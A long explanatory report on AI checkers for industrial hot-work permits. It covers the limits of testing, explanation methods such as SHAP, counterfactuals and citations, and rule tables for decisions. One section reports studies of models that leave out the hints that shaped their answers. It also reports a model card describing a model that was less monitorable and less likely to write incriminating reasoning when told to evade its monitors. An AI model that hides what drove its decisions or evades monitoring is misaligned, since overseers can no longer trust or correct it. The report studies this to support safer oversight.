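4. Test results alone therefore support reliance only within the tested conditions.

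There is a strong case that assurance must cover untested conditions. If only 20 yes-or-no facts mattered to a permit, such as whether it was raining or whether another crew was overhead, they could combine in 1,048,576 ways. It would take more than 52 years for all of these combinations to occur at the imaginary site, even if none repeated. Most are harmless or impossible, but rare ones can lead to accidents, as on Piper Alpha, where one pump failed while the other was missing a valve that fitters had removed.

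Knowing what a decision depends on lets engineers cover many conditions with a few tests. If they know that a checker subtracts the time of the gas test from the start time of the job, they can try a few ordinary cases and a few awkward ones, such as a gas test at 23:30 for a job at 00:30, and trust it with the rest. If nobody knows how the checker reaches its answer, a hundred correct answers on the day shift are weak evidence that it will be right when midnight falls between the gas test and the job.

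Two systems can refuse the welding permit for different reasons. One refuses because another crew will open a drain line nearby, and the other because the form contains the word "tank", which often appeared in refused permits. They do equally well on this test. The next request is for welding beside "vessel V-12", which holds the same flammable liquid, while a crew opens a drain line. The first system refuses again, but the second approves the job because the form doesn't contain "tank". On a third request, for welding beside a clean, empty water tank with no other work nearby, the second system refuses needlessly.

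Knowing the reason also shows that the better system refused the original permit without considering the eight-hour-old gas test or the missing isolation. It might therefore approve the welding if the other crew cancelled their job.

Testers can find out some of what an opaque system depends on by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, they could delete the drain line from the form or replace "tank" with "vessel". Such tests are easy to run, and every buyer should run them. But someone has to think of the change that matters, and a form with 20 facts has 190 pairs of facts that testers could change together, even before they alter the wording.

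Asking a model for its criteria is not a reliable way to learn how it decides. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* tested a model on a points system that doctors use to judge the likelihood of a blood clot in the lung. The model gave the correct points for all nine findings ten times out of ten. But when it classified 384 invented patients, its answers matched the points system in only about 42% of cases with one prompt and 63% with another. The prompts differed mainly in whether they listed the findings that were absent. An industrial site could likewise get a perfect statement of the rules from an AI permit checker and still not know how it would treat a permit.

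"Within the tested conditions" includes permits similar to those in the test, so a random sample of a site's hot-work permits can support relying on the checker for similar permits from that site. The difficulty is with permits unlike those tested. Suppose tests support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for familiar unsafe permits, but 1% of future unsafe permits involve unfamiliar conditions. If the checker missed all of those, its overall miss rate would be 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, eleven times the tested rate.

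That is the worst case, and the checker might do well on unfamiliar permits. But Adelard warns that AI is more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that are rare in its data, including those that arise when other equipment has failed, so it would be unwise to assume the same miss rate on those permits.

### People cannot fully explain themselves either

An experienced issuing authority may refuse a job because something about it looks wrong, without being able to say what. Companies rely on such judgements every day. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes the same problem in intensive care, where decisions to admit patients often involve intuition or hidden bias. Some writers therefore argue that it is unfair to expect AI to give explanations that nobody expects from doctors.

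People's risk scores vary too. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, cites a study in which scores varied by a factor of ten, and notes that even experienced assessors disagree. Each score is the product of three ratings, like Chambers's score for the factory vehicle, so if one assessor rates all three twice as high as another, their scores differ by a factor of eight.

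Unlike a model that gives no reasons, a person can answer a colleague's questions before work starts. If the issuing authority says "the drain line is shut", somebody can go and look. The answer may be a rationalisation of a decision made on instinct, but the check is still useful. People also tend to have different blind spots, so one shift may catch what another missed, whereas a company that installs the same model at ten sites may repeat the same error at all ten.

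This reply has weaknesses. It does not apply at a site where nobody questions the issuing authority. A company can also test a model on 10,000 altered permits overnight, which it could not do with a person. And for routine jobs where the worst outcome is minor, nobody asks the issuing authority for reasons, so there is little basis for demanding them from software.

### London's objection from medicine

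The philosopher Alex John London argues that reliable results can matter more than explanations. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts, doctors regularly prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. London, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, says that the causes of disease are often uncertain and that rigorous tests of a treatment are frequently more reliable than the theory behind it. He also warns that preferring a less accurate system puts patients at risk. On this view, a hospital should ask whether careful testing has shown that a system works, even if nobody knows why it does.

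Many writers on medical AI disagree. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus, with London as the leading figure on one side. Some critics answer that drug trial results carry over to new places better than AI test results. They cite a model for detecting eye disease that beat specialists during its development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. A permit checker could have similar trouble at a site with different forms or abbreviations.

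Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the quality of the model and its data, which buyers can discover if the developer is open about how it built and tested the system. They add that a wrong answer can come with a reasonable-sounding explanation. This is a good reply, because a site that learns that the training data contained no vessel-entry permits knows not to use the checker for them, even without understanding the model's reasoning. However, the site learns only where to stop relying on the checker. To extend the checker's use to vessel entry, it would need new tests or some knowledge of what the decisions depend on.

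Critics also dispute the comparison with lithium. A doctor who prescribes it may not know how it acts on the brain, but does know which facts about the patient led to the prescription. The doctor can therefore reconsider if the patient differs from the people in the trials. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* instead compares AI with radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because the machines can fail in ways that users need to control.

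London's argument also suits permits less well than medicine. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where causes are much better understood, and much permit work is closer to engineering. Sparks are known to ignite flammable vapour, for example, so a site can reasonably expect a permit refusal to cite such facts. How a tired crew will behave is less well understood, so London's argument applies better there.

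London's argument would allow a company to use an opaque permit checker without explanations, but only if there were rigorous evidence that it works. No published trial on live permits appears to provide that evidence.

### When the opaque system is more accurate

Suppose the imaginary site has 200 unsafe permits a year and must choose between two checkers. A set of readable rules misses 10% of the unsafe permits, or 20, while an opaque model misses 4%, or 8. Choosing the rules because people can understand them would let through 12 more unsafe permits a year, and some of those could lead to deaths.

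The model's 4% miss rate comes from tests, so it may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose 20 of the 200 unsafe permits involve such conditions. The model misses about 7 of the other 180, while the rules miss 20 of the 200 if their 10% miss rate still holds. The model then misses fewer overall unless it misses more than about 64% of the unfamiliar permits (12.8 of 20). If only 2 of the 200 are unfamiliar, the model misses fewer than the rules even if it misses both.

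The argument from untested conditions is therefore weak for a well-sampled task. One example is assigning body-part codes in the American injury survey, where the program learned from a huge number of cases and a single wrong code does little harm. The argument is stronger for permits if the few unfamiliar jobs are also the most dangerous, because a simple count of misses does not reflect how many people each miss could kill.

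The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may also be smaller than it seems. Blackman and Veerapen report Rudin's view that deep-learning models are not necessarily more accurate than models people can interpret. In the car-industry tests, a few simple rules beat several language models at rating severity.

Opacity also matters less if the model can only add warnings and never clear a permit, as in the safety case described earlier. In medicine, Blackman and Veerapen similarly find a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every opaque system that advises a doctor.

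### What opacity costs an accident investigation

In a hypothetical case, a checker approves the welding permit, the crew starts at 14:00 and vapour catches fire. Investigators find that the gas test was eight hours old, but they still need to know why the checker accepted it, because the remedy depends on the reason.

The checker may have had a wrong fact, such as a test time extracted as 13:00 instead of 06:00. The company would then correct the time and look for other misread times. Or the time may have been right but the rule wrong, because someone had set the limit at twelve hours. Every open permit that relied on that limit would then be suspect, and the company would have to correct the limit everywhere. Or the checker may have made a wrong inference, treating the test as current even though it had the right time and a two-hour limit. The company could then have ordinary software make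 that comparison.

A model can assign a risk category that doesn't match its own risk estimate. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, models estimated patients' risk of heart disease as a number and then assigned a risk category. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its own number in only 15 of 40 cases. Better patient data would not have fixed this mismatch. When a fixed calculation determined the category instead, GPT-4o's agreement with the reference answers rose from a weighted kappa of 0.61 to 0.90.

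The Piper Alpha investigators could distinguish these possibilities well enough to be useful. The night shift's decision to start pump A was reasonable given what they knew, but they did not know that its valve was missing. The remedy therefore had to include better handovers and links between permits, because training the operators to reason more carefully about pumps would not have given them that information.

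If the checker is opaque, investigators may be unable to tell whether an error came from a wrong fact or a wrong rule. Adelard considers it infeasible to trace how a faulty input affects a complex AI model's output. The company might correct the time field and leave the twelve-hour limit in place, or it might shut down the checker at every site because it cannot tell how far the problem extends. Shutting it down is safer, but the company loses whatever protection the checker gave.

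Investigators can run the permit again with one fact changed to see whether that fact affected the decision. If the checker refuses the job when they enter the correct test time, the wrong time probably caused the approval. This works only if the company has kept the original inputs, settings and model version. If the output varies between identical runs, investigators may have to repeat the run a hundred times. A result of 93 refusals and 7 approvals would show that the approval was unusual, but not why it happened on the day of the fire.

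*Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, a post for process-safety professionals, suggests that anyone using AI in their work ask whether they would sign the analysis if they knew an experienced investigator would review it after an incident. An issuing authority who cannot say why the checker approved the welding could still sign with confidence after personally checking the gas test, the isolation and the drain line.

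## Explanation: what the available methods reveal and whether they are faithful

An AI permit checker can display reasons for its decisions, such as a chart of the facts that most affected the decision, a link to a site procedure or a paragraph of text. If the reasons are accurate, the issuing authority can check them before signing and investigators can use them after an accident, but plausible, inaccurate reasons may hide errors from both.

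### Who needs the explanation

A welder whose permit the AI checker has refused mainly needs to know what to do next. A message such as "The gas test is eight hours old, so take a new one" is enough. The issuing authority needs the facts behind the decision and the source of each, so that someone can check them on site. An assessor, who decides whether the site should rely on the checker, needs to know how it treats many different permits. An investigator needs to know what produced one specific output from the version of the model in use that day.

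Few methods serve all of these people. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) notes that the most widely used methods produce numerical scores or plots designed for developers and data scientists. It also cites a review of industrial fault diagnosis that found significant gaps in explanations for end users. A chart that gives "gas test age" a score of 0.45 might help a developer fix the model, but it doesn't tell the welder whether to take another test.

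### Faithful, plausible and complete

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation is complete if it includes everything that affected the decision.

The defective checker from the previous section refused the welding permit because the form contained the word "tank". If it displayed "another crew will open a drain line nearby", the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would be "the form contains the word 'tank'", although this would sound absurd. If the contractor's name had also affected the decision, that explanation would still be faithful about the word "tank" but would be incomplete.

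The absurd explanation is the most useful to an assessor because it shows that the checker is defective. Experts judging explanations by how sensible they sound would probably rate it lowest.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input fact a score for its contribution to the output. A popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The Shapley value of fact *i* is

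φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of facts, and the sum covers every group S of facts that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. f(S) is the model's output given only the facts in S, so the last bracket is the change in output when fact *i* is added to S. The factorials average this change over every order in which the facts could be added.

Suppose a checker gives the welding permit a risk score out of 100, and only two facts matter:

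| Facts included | Risk score |
|---|---:|
| Neither | 10 |
| Old gas test only | 40 |
| Drain line only | 30 |
| Both | 90 |

With two facts there are only two orders, so each change has a weight of ½:

Old gas test: ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 45

Drain line: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 40) = 35

The two values add up to 80, the difference between the permit's score of 90 and the starting score of 10. A large part of the method's appeal is that it accounts for the whole score.

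However, the values may not reveal what would change the decision. A lax checker might refuse a job only if it has both faults, while a strict one refuses if it has either. If a refusal counts as 100 and an approval as 0, the gas test's value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50 for the lax checker and ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 for the strict one. The drain line also gets 50 from both, so the two explanations are identical. But if the crew took a fresh gas test, the lax checker would approve the welding with the drain line still due to open, and the strict one would refuse it.

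The software also cannot simply leave a fact out of a permit, because even a missing gas test time is information. Instead, it typically substitutes values from other permits and averages the results, so the explanation of one permit depends partly on how the model treats very different ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can assign importance to a fact that is irrelevant to the prediction and zero to one that is relevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such errors to the averages.

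For example, a badly trained checker might give the welding permit 40 points, but 10 if the crew corrected either fault alone and 100 if they corrected both. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is also 40. Shapley values divide the difference between the permit's score and the average among the faults. Here that difference is zero and both faults affect the score equally, so each gets a Shapley value of zero, even though correcting the gas test alone would cut the score from 40 to 10. No sensible checker would score permits this way, but finding the ones that do is a good reason to want explanations.

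The proof shows that such errors can happen, but not how common they are. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and a similar method, LIME, on groups of models that predict about equally well. Both failed its faithfulness test in 6% of cases on Californian house prices. On wine quality data, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. A site therefore cannot assume that a method that did well on one dataset will do well on its permits.

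LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case, then reports what the simple model relied on. As *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out, the explanation may not be faithful to the original model, so users need to know how closely the simple model copies it. Several of these methods rely on random sampling, so the same permit can get slightly different scores each time it is explained.

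### Attribution on industrial data

Two tests on simulated plants come closer to the hazardous industries. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP with integrated gradients on a neural network that identifies faults in the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each reading as the readings move from a baseline to their actual values.

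For a fault in the reactor's cooling water, SHAP and integrated gradients both gave their highest scores to the reactor temperature, the cooling water's outlet temperature and its flow. For a random change in the composition of one feed, SHAP pointed to the compressor's power and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients pointed to the reactor's cooling water. The network was 99% accurate on both faults. An operator might go to a different part of the plant depending on which method the company used.

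Gravanis and colleagues found similar differences for three other faults and thought that SHAP might be more informative. They judged the explanations against their own knowledge of the process, which tests plausibility. If the network identified the feed fault from its side effects on the reactor's cooling water, integrated gradients would have been more faithful, even though its explanation was further from the root cause.

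In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) tested explanation methods on a simulated electric arc furnace, where they could calculate exactly how much each input affected the carbon content of the steel. SHAP and LIME failed to recover these effects. Methods based on averaged sensitivities did better when the model was accurate, though the researchers acknowledge that their scoring favours such methods.

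They also scored the explanations against the furnace's behaviour, not the model's. If a model had learned that more oxygen raises the carbon content, when in fact it lowers it, a faithful explanation of that model would score badly. SHAP's low scores are therefore a good reason not to use it to learn how a furnace works, but weaker evidence that it misrepresents what a model does.

### Counterfactual explanations

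A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. If *f*(*x*) is the decision for the original input *x*, the method looks for the input *x*′ that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) such that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*). People at the site can use this more easily than a list of scores because it resembles an instruction.

Suppose the checker refused the welding permit only because the gas test was more than two hours old. The test was at 06:00 and the job starts at 14:00. Moving the test to 12:00 would reverse the decision, and so would moving the start to 08:00. Both are changes of six hours, so a program that compares only the size of the change would rank them equally. But a crew that submits the request at 11:30 can still take a gas test at noon, while it can no longer start work at 08:00. The new test may also not give the same reading of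 zero. Somebody who knows the site has to specify which facts the crew can change, and in which direction.

The smallest edit to the text that reverses a decision can be even more misleading. If a checker refuses because the isolation is missing, deleting two words from "to be isolated before start" might reverse the decision, although the isolation itself could take a technician an hour. Showing the counterfactual as a change to the form would show a hurried crew what to type, so the checker should instead describe the work and request evidence that someone has done it.

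Counterfactuals can also expose a dangerous checker. If changing the time of the gas test is enough to get the original permit approved, the checker has ignored both the missing isolation and the other crew.

Language models can write their own counterfactuals, which are edits to an input meant to change the model's answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether these edits did change the answer. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size was associated with a gain of 12 percentage points. A successful edit shows that something in the edit affected the output, but not that a crew could make the change on a real plant.

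### Source citation

A checker may cite a genuine site procedure that does not support its conclusion. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, propose that experts rate the support for AI-written safety statements about medical devices as direct, partial, none or contradiction. They have published the proposal but no results. Their ratings would work for permits too. Suppose the checker claims that an eight-hour-old gas test is acceptable for the welding job. These invented procedures would support the claim to different degrees:

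| Text of the cited procedure | Support |
|---|---|
| "A gas test remains valid for the whole 12-hour shift." | Direct |
| "Test for gas before hot work begins." | Partial |
| "Report faulty gas detectors to the control room." | None |
| "Repeat any gas test more than two hours old." | Contradiction |

The partial case is the easiest to miss. The procedure is about gas tests and hot work, and the crew tested before starting, but the procedure doesn't limit how old a test may be.

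A citation can also support a conclusion without having produced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that can already name the capital of Germany and then searches for a document that supports its answer, so the citation is correct even though the answer did not come from it.

This may not matter for today's permit, because the issuing authority can read the procedure and confirm the rule. But if the site later cuts the limit from two hours to one, a model that learned the two-hour limit in training might keep applying it while citing the new procedure. HARNESS adds past incidents to its prompt, and a report can likewise cite an incident that had no effect on its conclusions.

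In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model's citation shifts from one passage to another. They gave small language models questions with five passages each and required a citation after every sentence. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

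With the baseline model, this happened for 145 of 1,123 claims (about 13%) on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. Further training that rewarded correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The models were much smaller than the best current ones, and the added words gave the wrong passage some connection with the answer. But site procedures repeat many of one another's phrases, so a permit checker would often face passages with similar wording but different meanings.

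The experiment also shows why such tests need a control. In one variant, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, and 79% to 90% of the new answers cited it. Without the added words, the figure was 100%, so the high rate is not strong evidence of unfaithful citation.

### Written reasons

If a language model writes "approved" before giving its reasons, those written reasons cannot have produced the decision. If the reasons come first, they can influence the decision, but so can everything else in the prompt. For example, a note on a welding permit form saying "same job approved yesterday" could make the model more likely to approve the job. The model could then write only that the gas reading was zero and the crew is experienced. Both statements may be true, but they would not show the reader that the note had affected the decision.

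Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting hints in questions and checking whether the model discloses the hints that influenced its answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential 2025 experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

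Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged this. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

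How often models disclosed a hint depended heavily on its type. They disclosed 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those that quoted an expert's opinion, and 35.5% of those that said the model had given the same answer before. The two types disclosed less often are the most likely to appear on a permit, as "the area manager is happy with this" or "approved last week".

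A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. These figures are rough because a keyword may appear without any admission of influence. But an issuing authority who sees only a short final explanation could miss most of what the reasoning would show. A company should find out whether its supplier keeps the full reasoning and lets investigators read it.

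The exact rates deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of influential hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit and his criterion was broader. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. If so, the hints did not influence those answers, there was nothing to disclose, and the true rates would be higher.

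*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary benchmark questions without planted hints, although reasoning models were generally more faithful than others.

Young cites a good argument from Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be very informative for monitoring even if it is not completely faithful. If the checker wrongly writes that the gas test was at 13:00, the issuing authority can see the error whether or not that sentence determined the decision. A mistake in the written reasons is therefore a good reason to stop the job, but sensible reasons are weak evidence that the decision was sound.

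Newer models may make this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its reasoning is less able to detect what it is doing. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

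These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, and that there was no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. Nobody would tell a permit checker to evade monitoring, so the results are only indirect evidence about permits. They still suggest that a company revalidating its checker after changing the model should also test the written reasons, because a more capable model will not necessarily give more revealing reasons.

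One way to avoid much of the problem is to have the model translate the question into a program that an ordinary computer then runs. The program determines the answer, although the model may translate the question incorrectly. The case for making decisions readable from the start builds on this idea.

### Checks an assessor can run

An assessor can test an explanation without access to the model's internals by using it to predict what will happen when the input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Would this change your answer?*, using an AI agent that looked for strange behaviour in other models, proposed a cause and tested it.

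In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a short piece of random-number code as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. To test whether the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error, the agent renamed them "a" and "b", which left the calculation unchanged. The error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. A full investigation typically took 5 to 15 such experiments and cost a dollar or two.

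Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. Another AI model predicted the effect of an edit no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone. For now, an assessor who can run the checker will probably learn more by editing permits and rerunning it than by buying such a tool.

The assessor should start with a permit whose only fault is an old gas test. The welding permit has three faults, so if the explanation attributes the refusal to the gas test and the assessor enters a fresh one, a good checker should still refuse the job because of the isolation and the drain line. Each edit should also change only one thing. Deleting the drain line would also shorten the form and remove any mention of flammable liquid, so it is better to replace the entry with a harmless job of similar length.

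The checks below use many runs of both the edited and the unedited permit, so that the assessor does not mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the edit.

| Check | Result that counts as a pass | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the fact said to be decisive | The decision changes much more often than in unedited runs | The fact affects the decision on this permit | Whether other facts matter too |
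| Change facts the explanation omits, such as the contractor's name | The decision stays the same | Those facts, changed in that way, do not alter it | Facts and combinations the assessor did not try |
| Remove the cited source | The decision changes, or the checker refers the permit to a person | The output depends on having the source | Whether the source supports the conclusion |
| Change the limit in a test copy of the source, for example from two hours to twelve | The decision follows the new limit | The checker applies that part of the text | Whether it applies the rest |
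| Reword the permit without changing its facts | The decision and the reasons stay the same | They do not depend on those differences in wording | Whether they are right |

The check fails if the decision stays the same after the assessor removes the source, but the checker may have found the same rule in another document or learned it in training. Changing the limit in every document that contains it helps to tell these apart. If the checker still applies a two-hour limit after every copy has been changed to twelve, it is not using the site's procedures.

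Thirty runs on one permit show how the checker treats that permit, but the assessor needs many different permits to judge its explanations in general. Even if the fact cited in the explanation proves to matter on all 30 of 30 independent permits, by the rule of three it could still be the wrong fact on up to about 10% of similar permits.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Parcalabescu and Frank regard existing faithfulness tests as measures of whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not of how the model works internally. Two checkers could respond identically to every edit the assessor tries and still reach their decisions differently, so they might disagree about unfamiliar permits, such as those for vessel entry.

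## Stated decision logic: what it contains, what it secures and where it fails

An assessor who edits permits and reruns an opaque checker is trying to work out what determines its results. A company can avoid much of that work by choosing the conditions itself, writing them down and having ordinary software apply them. This makes some errors much easier to find and correct. But the software still needs the right facts, and the company may choose the wrong conditions.

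### The seven parts

A stated decision logic has seven parts. The table gives an example of each for one requirement, the gas test before welding. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Example for the gas test |
|---|---|
| Required facts | Place, time and result of the latest test, and the planned start of work |
| Acceptable evidence | The detector's own electronic record, not a time that someone typed on the form |
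| Conditions and thresholds | No gas found, and a test no more than two hours old when work starts |
| Precedence | If the procedure for that part of the plant sets a different limit, the shorter limit applies |
| Missing facts | If the record lacks a place, time or result, a supervisor must settle the matter before the permit goes further |
| Override | The site manager may extend the time limit once, in writing, but nobody may override a reading above zero |
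| Version | Hot-work rules, version 3, in force since 1 October |

A threshold alone doesn't fully specify a decision. If a site's only rule is that gas tests must be less than two hours old, it has not decided whether the crew's word is enough or what happens if the form gives no time. Recording the version of the rules matters most after an accident, when investigators need to rerun the decision with the rules that applied that day.

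Readers of policy documents usually have to supply some of these parts themselves. HSE's guidance on permits, for example, gives principles that a site can use to assess its own system. A site procedure might add that gas tests must be "recent", and two supervisors following it could disagree about whether a three-hour-old test qualifies.

A prompt can contain all seven parts and still not settle the decision, because the model may not follow them, as with the model that reproduced the points system for blood clots perfectly but often misapplied it to patients. Reasons that a model writes after deciding are not a decision logic either, even if they match the site's rules word for word, because they had no part in the decision.

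### A decision table for the welding permit

The table below applies the same approach to the whole welding permit. Each row can lead the software to refuse the permit or refer it to a named person. If the software does neither, the permit passes to the issuing authority.

| Fact | Acceptable evidence | Refuse if | Refer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas test at the work site | Detector's record | It found gas, or will be over 2 hours old at the start | Place, time or result is missing |
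| Gas monitoring during the job | Name of the person and number of the detector | The crew plan none | The form does not mention it |
| Isolation | Lock numbers and a signed proof test | It is not complete | It differs from the site's standard method |
| Other jobs within 15 metres | Live list of permits | Another crew will open equipment holding flammable material during the welding | The list is unavailable, or a time, distance or substance is missing |
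| Distance to stored flammable liquid | Site plan | Under 5 metres | 5 to 15 metres |
| Type of job | Job description | The site bans the method | It includes anything the rules do not cover |

If any row gives a refusal, the overall result is a refusal. If none does but at least one gives a referral, the result is a referral. The software checks every row even after it finds a reason to refuse, so that the crew learn about all the problems at once.

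The two-hour limit and the distances are illustrative, but several rows have a published basis. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) advises monitoring for gas before and during hot work, even where nobody expects any, as one of seven lessons in its *Hot Work Fact Sheet*. Another lesson, as summarised in J. J. Keller's *CSB fact sheet describes safe hot work practices*, is to drain or purge all equipment and piping before hot work starts, and to test surrounding tanks and adjacent spaces when welding near storage tanks. The isolation row addresses one of the permit failures on HSE's list.

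The software refuses the welding permit because the gas test was done at 06:00 and will be eight hours old when the crew want to start at 14:00. It also refuses because the isolation is only "to be isolated before start". The form does not mention gas monitoring during the job, and there is a tank 8 metres away. Each of these leads to a referral.

For the drain line, the software cannot tell whether the jobs overlap, because the other crew will open the line at 15:00 but the welding request gives no finishing time. The software also lacks the exact distance and the contents of the line, so the row gives a referral. An experienced issuing authority might have assumed an overlap, which would be safe here, but on a busy morning it would be just as easy to assume there was none.

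There are two grounds for refusal and three for referral, so the permit is refused. Suppose the crew then take a new gas test at 13:00, finish the isolation and name someone to monitor the air, while the other crew postpone their job until the next day. Only the distance to the tank remains as a ground for referral, so the permit goes to the site's safety engineer, who might ask for a screen or have the welding done elsewhere. If the tank had been 20 metres away, the permit would have passed and gone to the issuing authority, who would still inspect the site, because a pass means only that these rules gave no reason to stop the job.

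### Coded rules, instructed models and unconstrained models

One way for a company to use a language model with this table is to have the model extract the facts from the form and a conventional program apply the rules. Engineers can read such a program, test every branch and know how it will treat any set of facts. If the site cuts the gas-test limit from two hours to one, they change one number and rerun last year's permits to see which results differ.

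Alternatively, the model could receive the table in its prompt and make the decision. This takes less programming, and the model may better handle a form that describes something the programmers did not expect. But nobody can then be certain from the table how the model will treat a permit. Engineers have to test the model, as with any opaque system, and test it again after each change to the rules or the model.

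An unconstrained model would receive only the form and a question about whether the job is safe to start. It might notice hazards that no rule mentions, but the site would have no agreed criteria for checking its answer, and a new version of the model could apply different criteria without anyone knowing.

Of these designs, only coded rules fully meet the definition of a stated decision logic. However, they shift the risk to the facts the model supplies, because the program applies the rules correctly even when those facts are wrong.

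Suppose the program needs five facts from the form: the time of the gas test, its result, the start time, the state of the isolation and the distance to the tank. If the model extracts each fact correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About 9.6% of permits would therefore rest on at least one wrong fact. To get all five facts right on 99% of permits, the model would need to be about 99.8% accurate on each fact.

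The errors may not be independent. A badly scanned form could make all five facts wrong at once, in which case as few as 2% of permits would be affected. Many wrong facts would also leave the result unchanged. If the model recorded the time of the original gas test as 13:00, the unfinished isolation would still lead to a refusal. But 9.6% of the imaginary site's 200 unsafe permits is about 19, nearly as many as the 20 that its issuing authorities missed. The company would need to know how many of those 19 the program would pass.

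The simplest remedy is to give the model fewer facts to extract. A detector can send its readings straight to the permit system, and the crew can choose the start time from a menu. If the model extracts only two facts from free text, and the other three are reliable, the share of permits with a wrong fact falls to about 4%.

### Tests of models with explicit rules

The closest published test of coded rules with extracted facts comes from medical billing, where clerks check whether a doctor's notes support the items on a bill. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, used a program to find the price list valid on the treatment date and check quantities and forbidden combinations. A language model then judged whether the notes supported each item, contradicted it or lacked required information. The model had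 to quote the notes word for word to claim support or contradiction, and the program discarded any judgement whose quotation it could not find in the notes. The system was fail-closed, meaning that a missing rule or a failed assessment could never lead to acceptance.

The researchers compared this system with the same model given the whole price list and all the instructions in one prompt. They used 36 invented bills, 27 of which should not have been accepted.

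| Model | Correct, coded rules | Correct, prompt only | False acceptances, coded rules | False acceptances, prompt only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

In total, the systems with coded rules got 111 of 144 results right, compared with 118 for the prompts alone, but wrongly accepted 6 bills instead of 16. That trade-off would suit permit decisions, where a false approval is the worse error. However, most of the drop in wrong acceptances came from one weak model, and Qwen3 4B did slightly worse. Each model processed the bills only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

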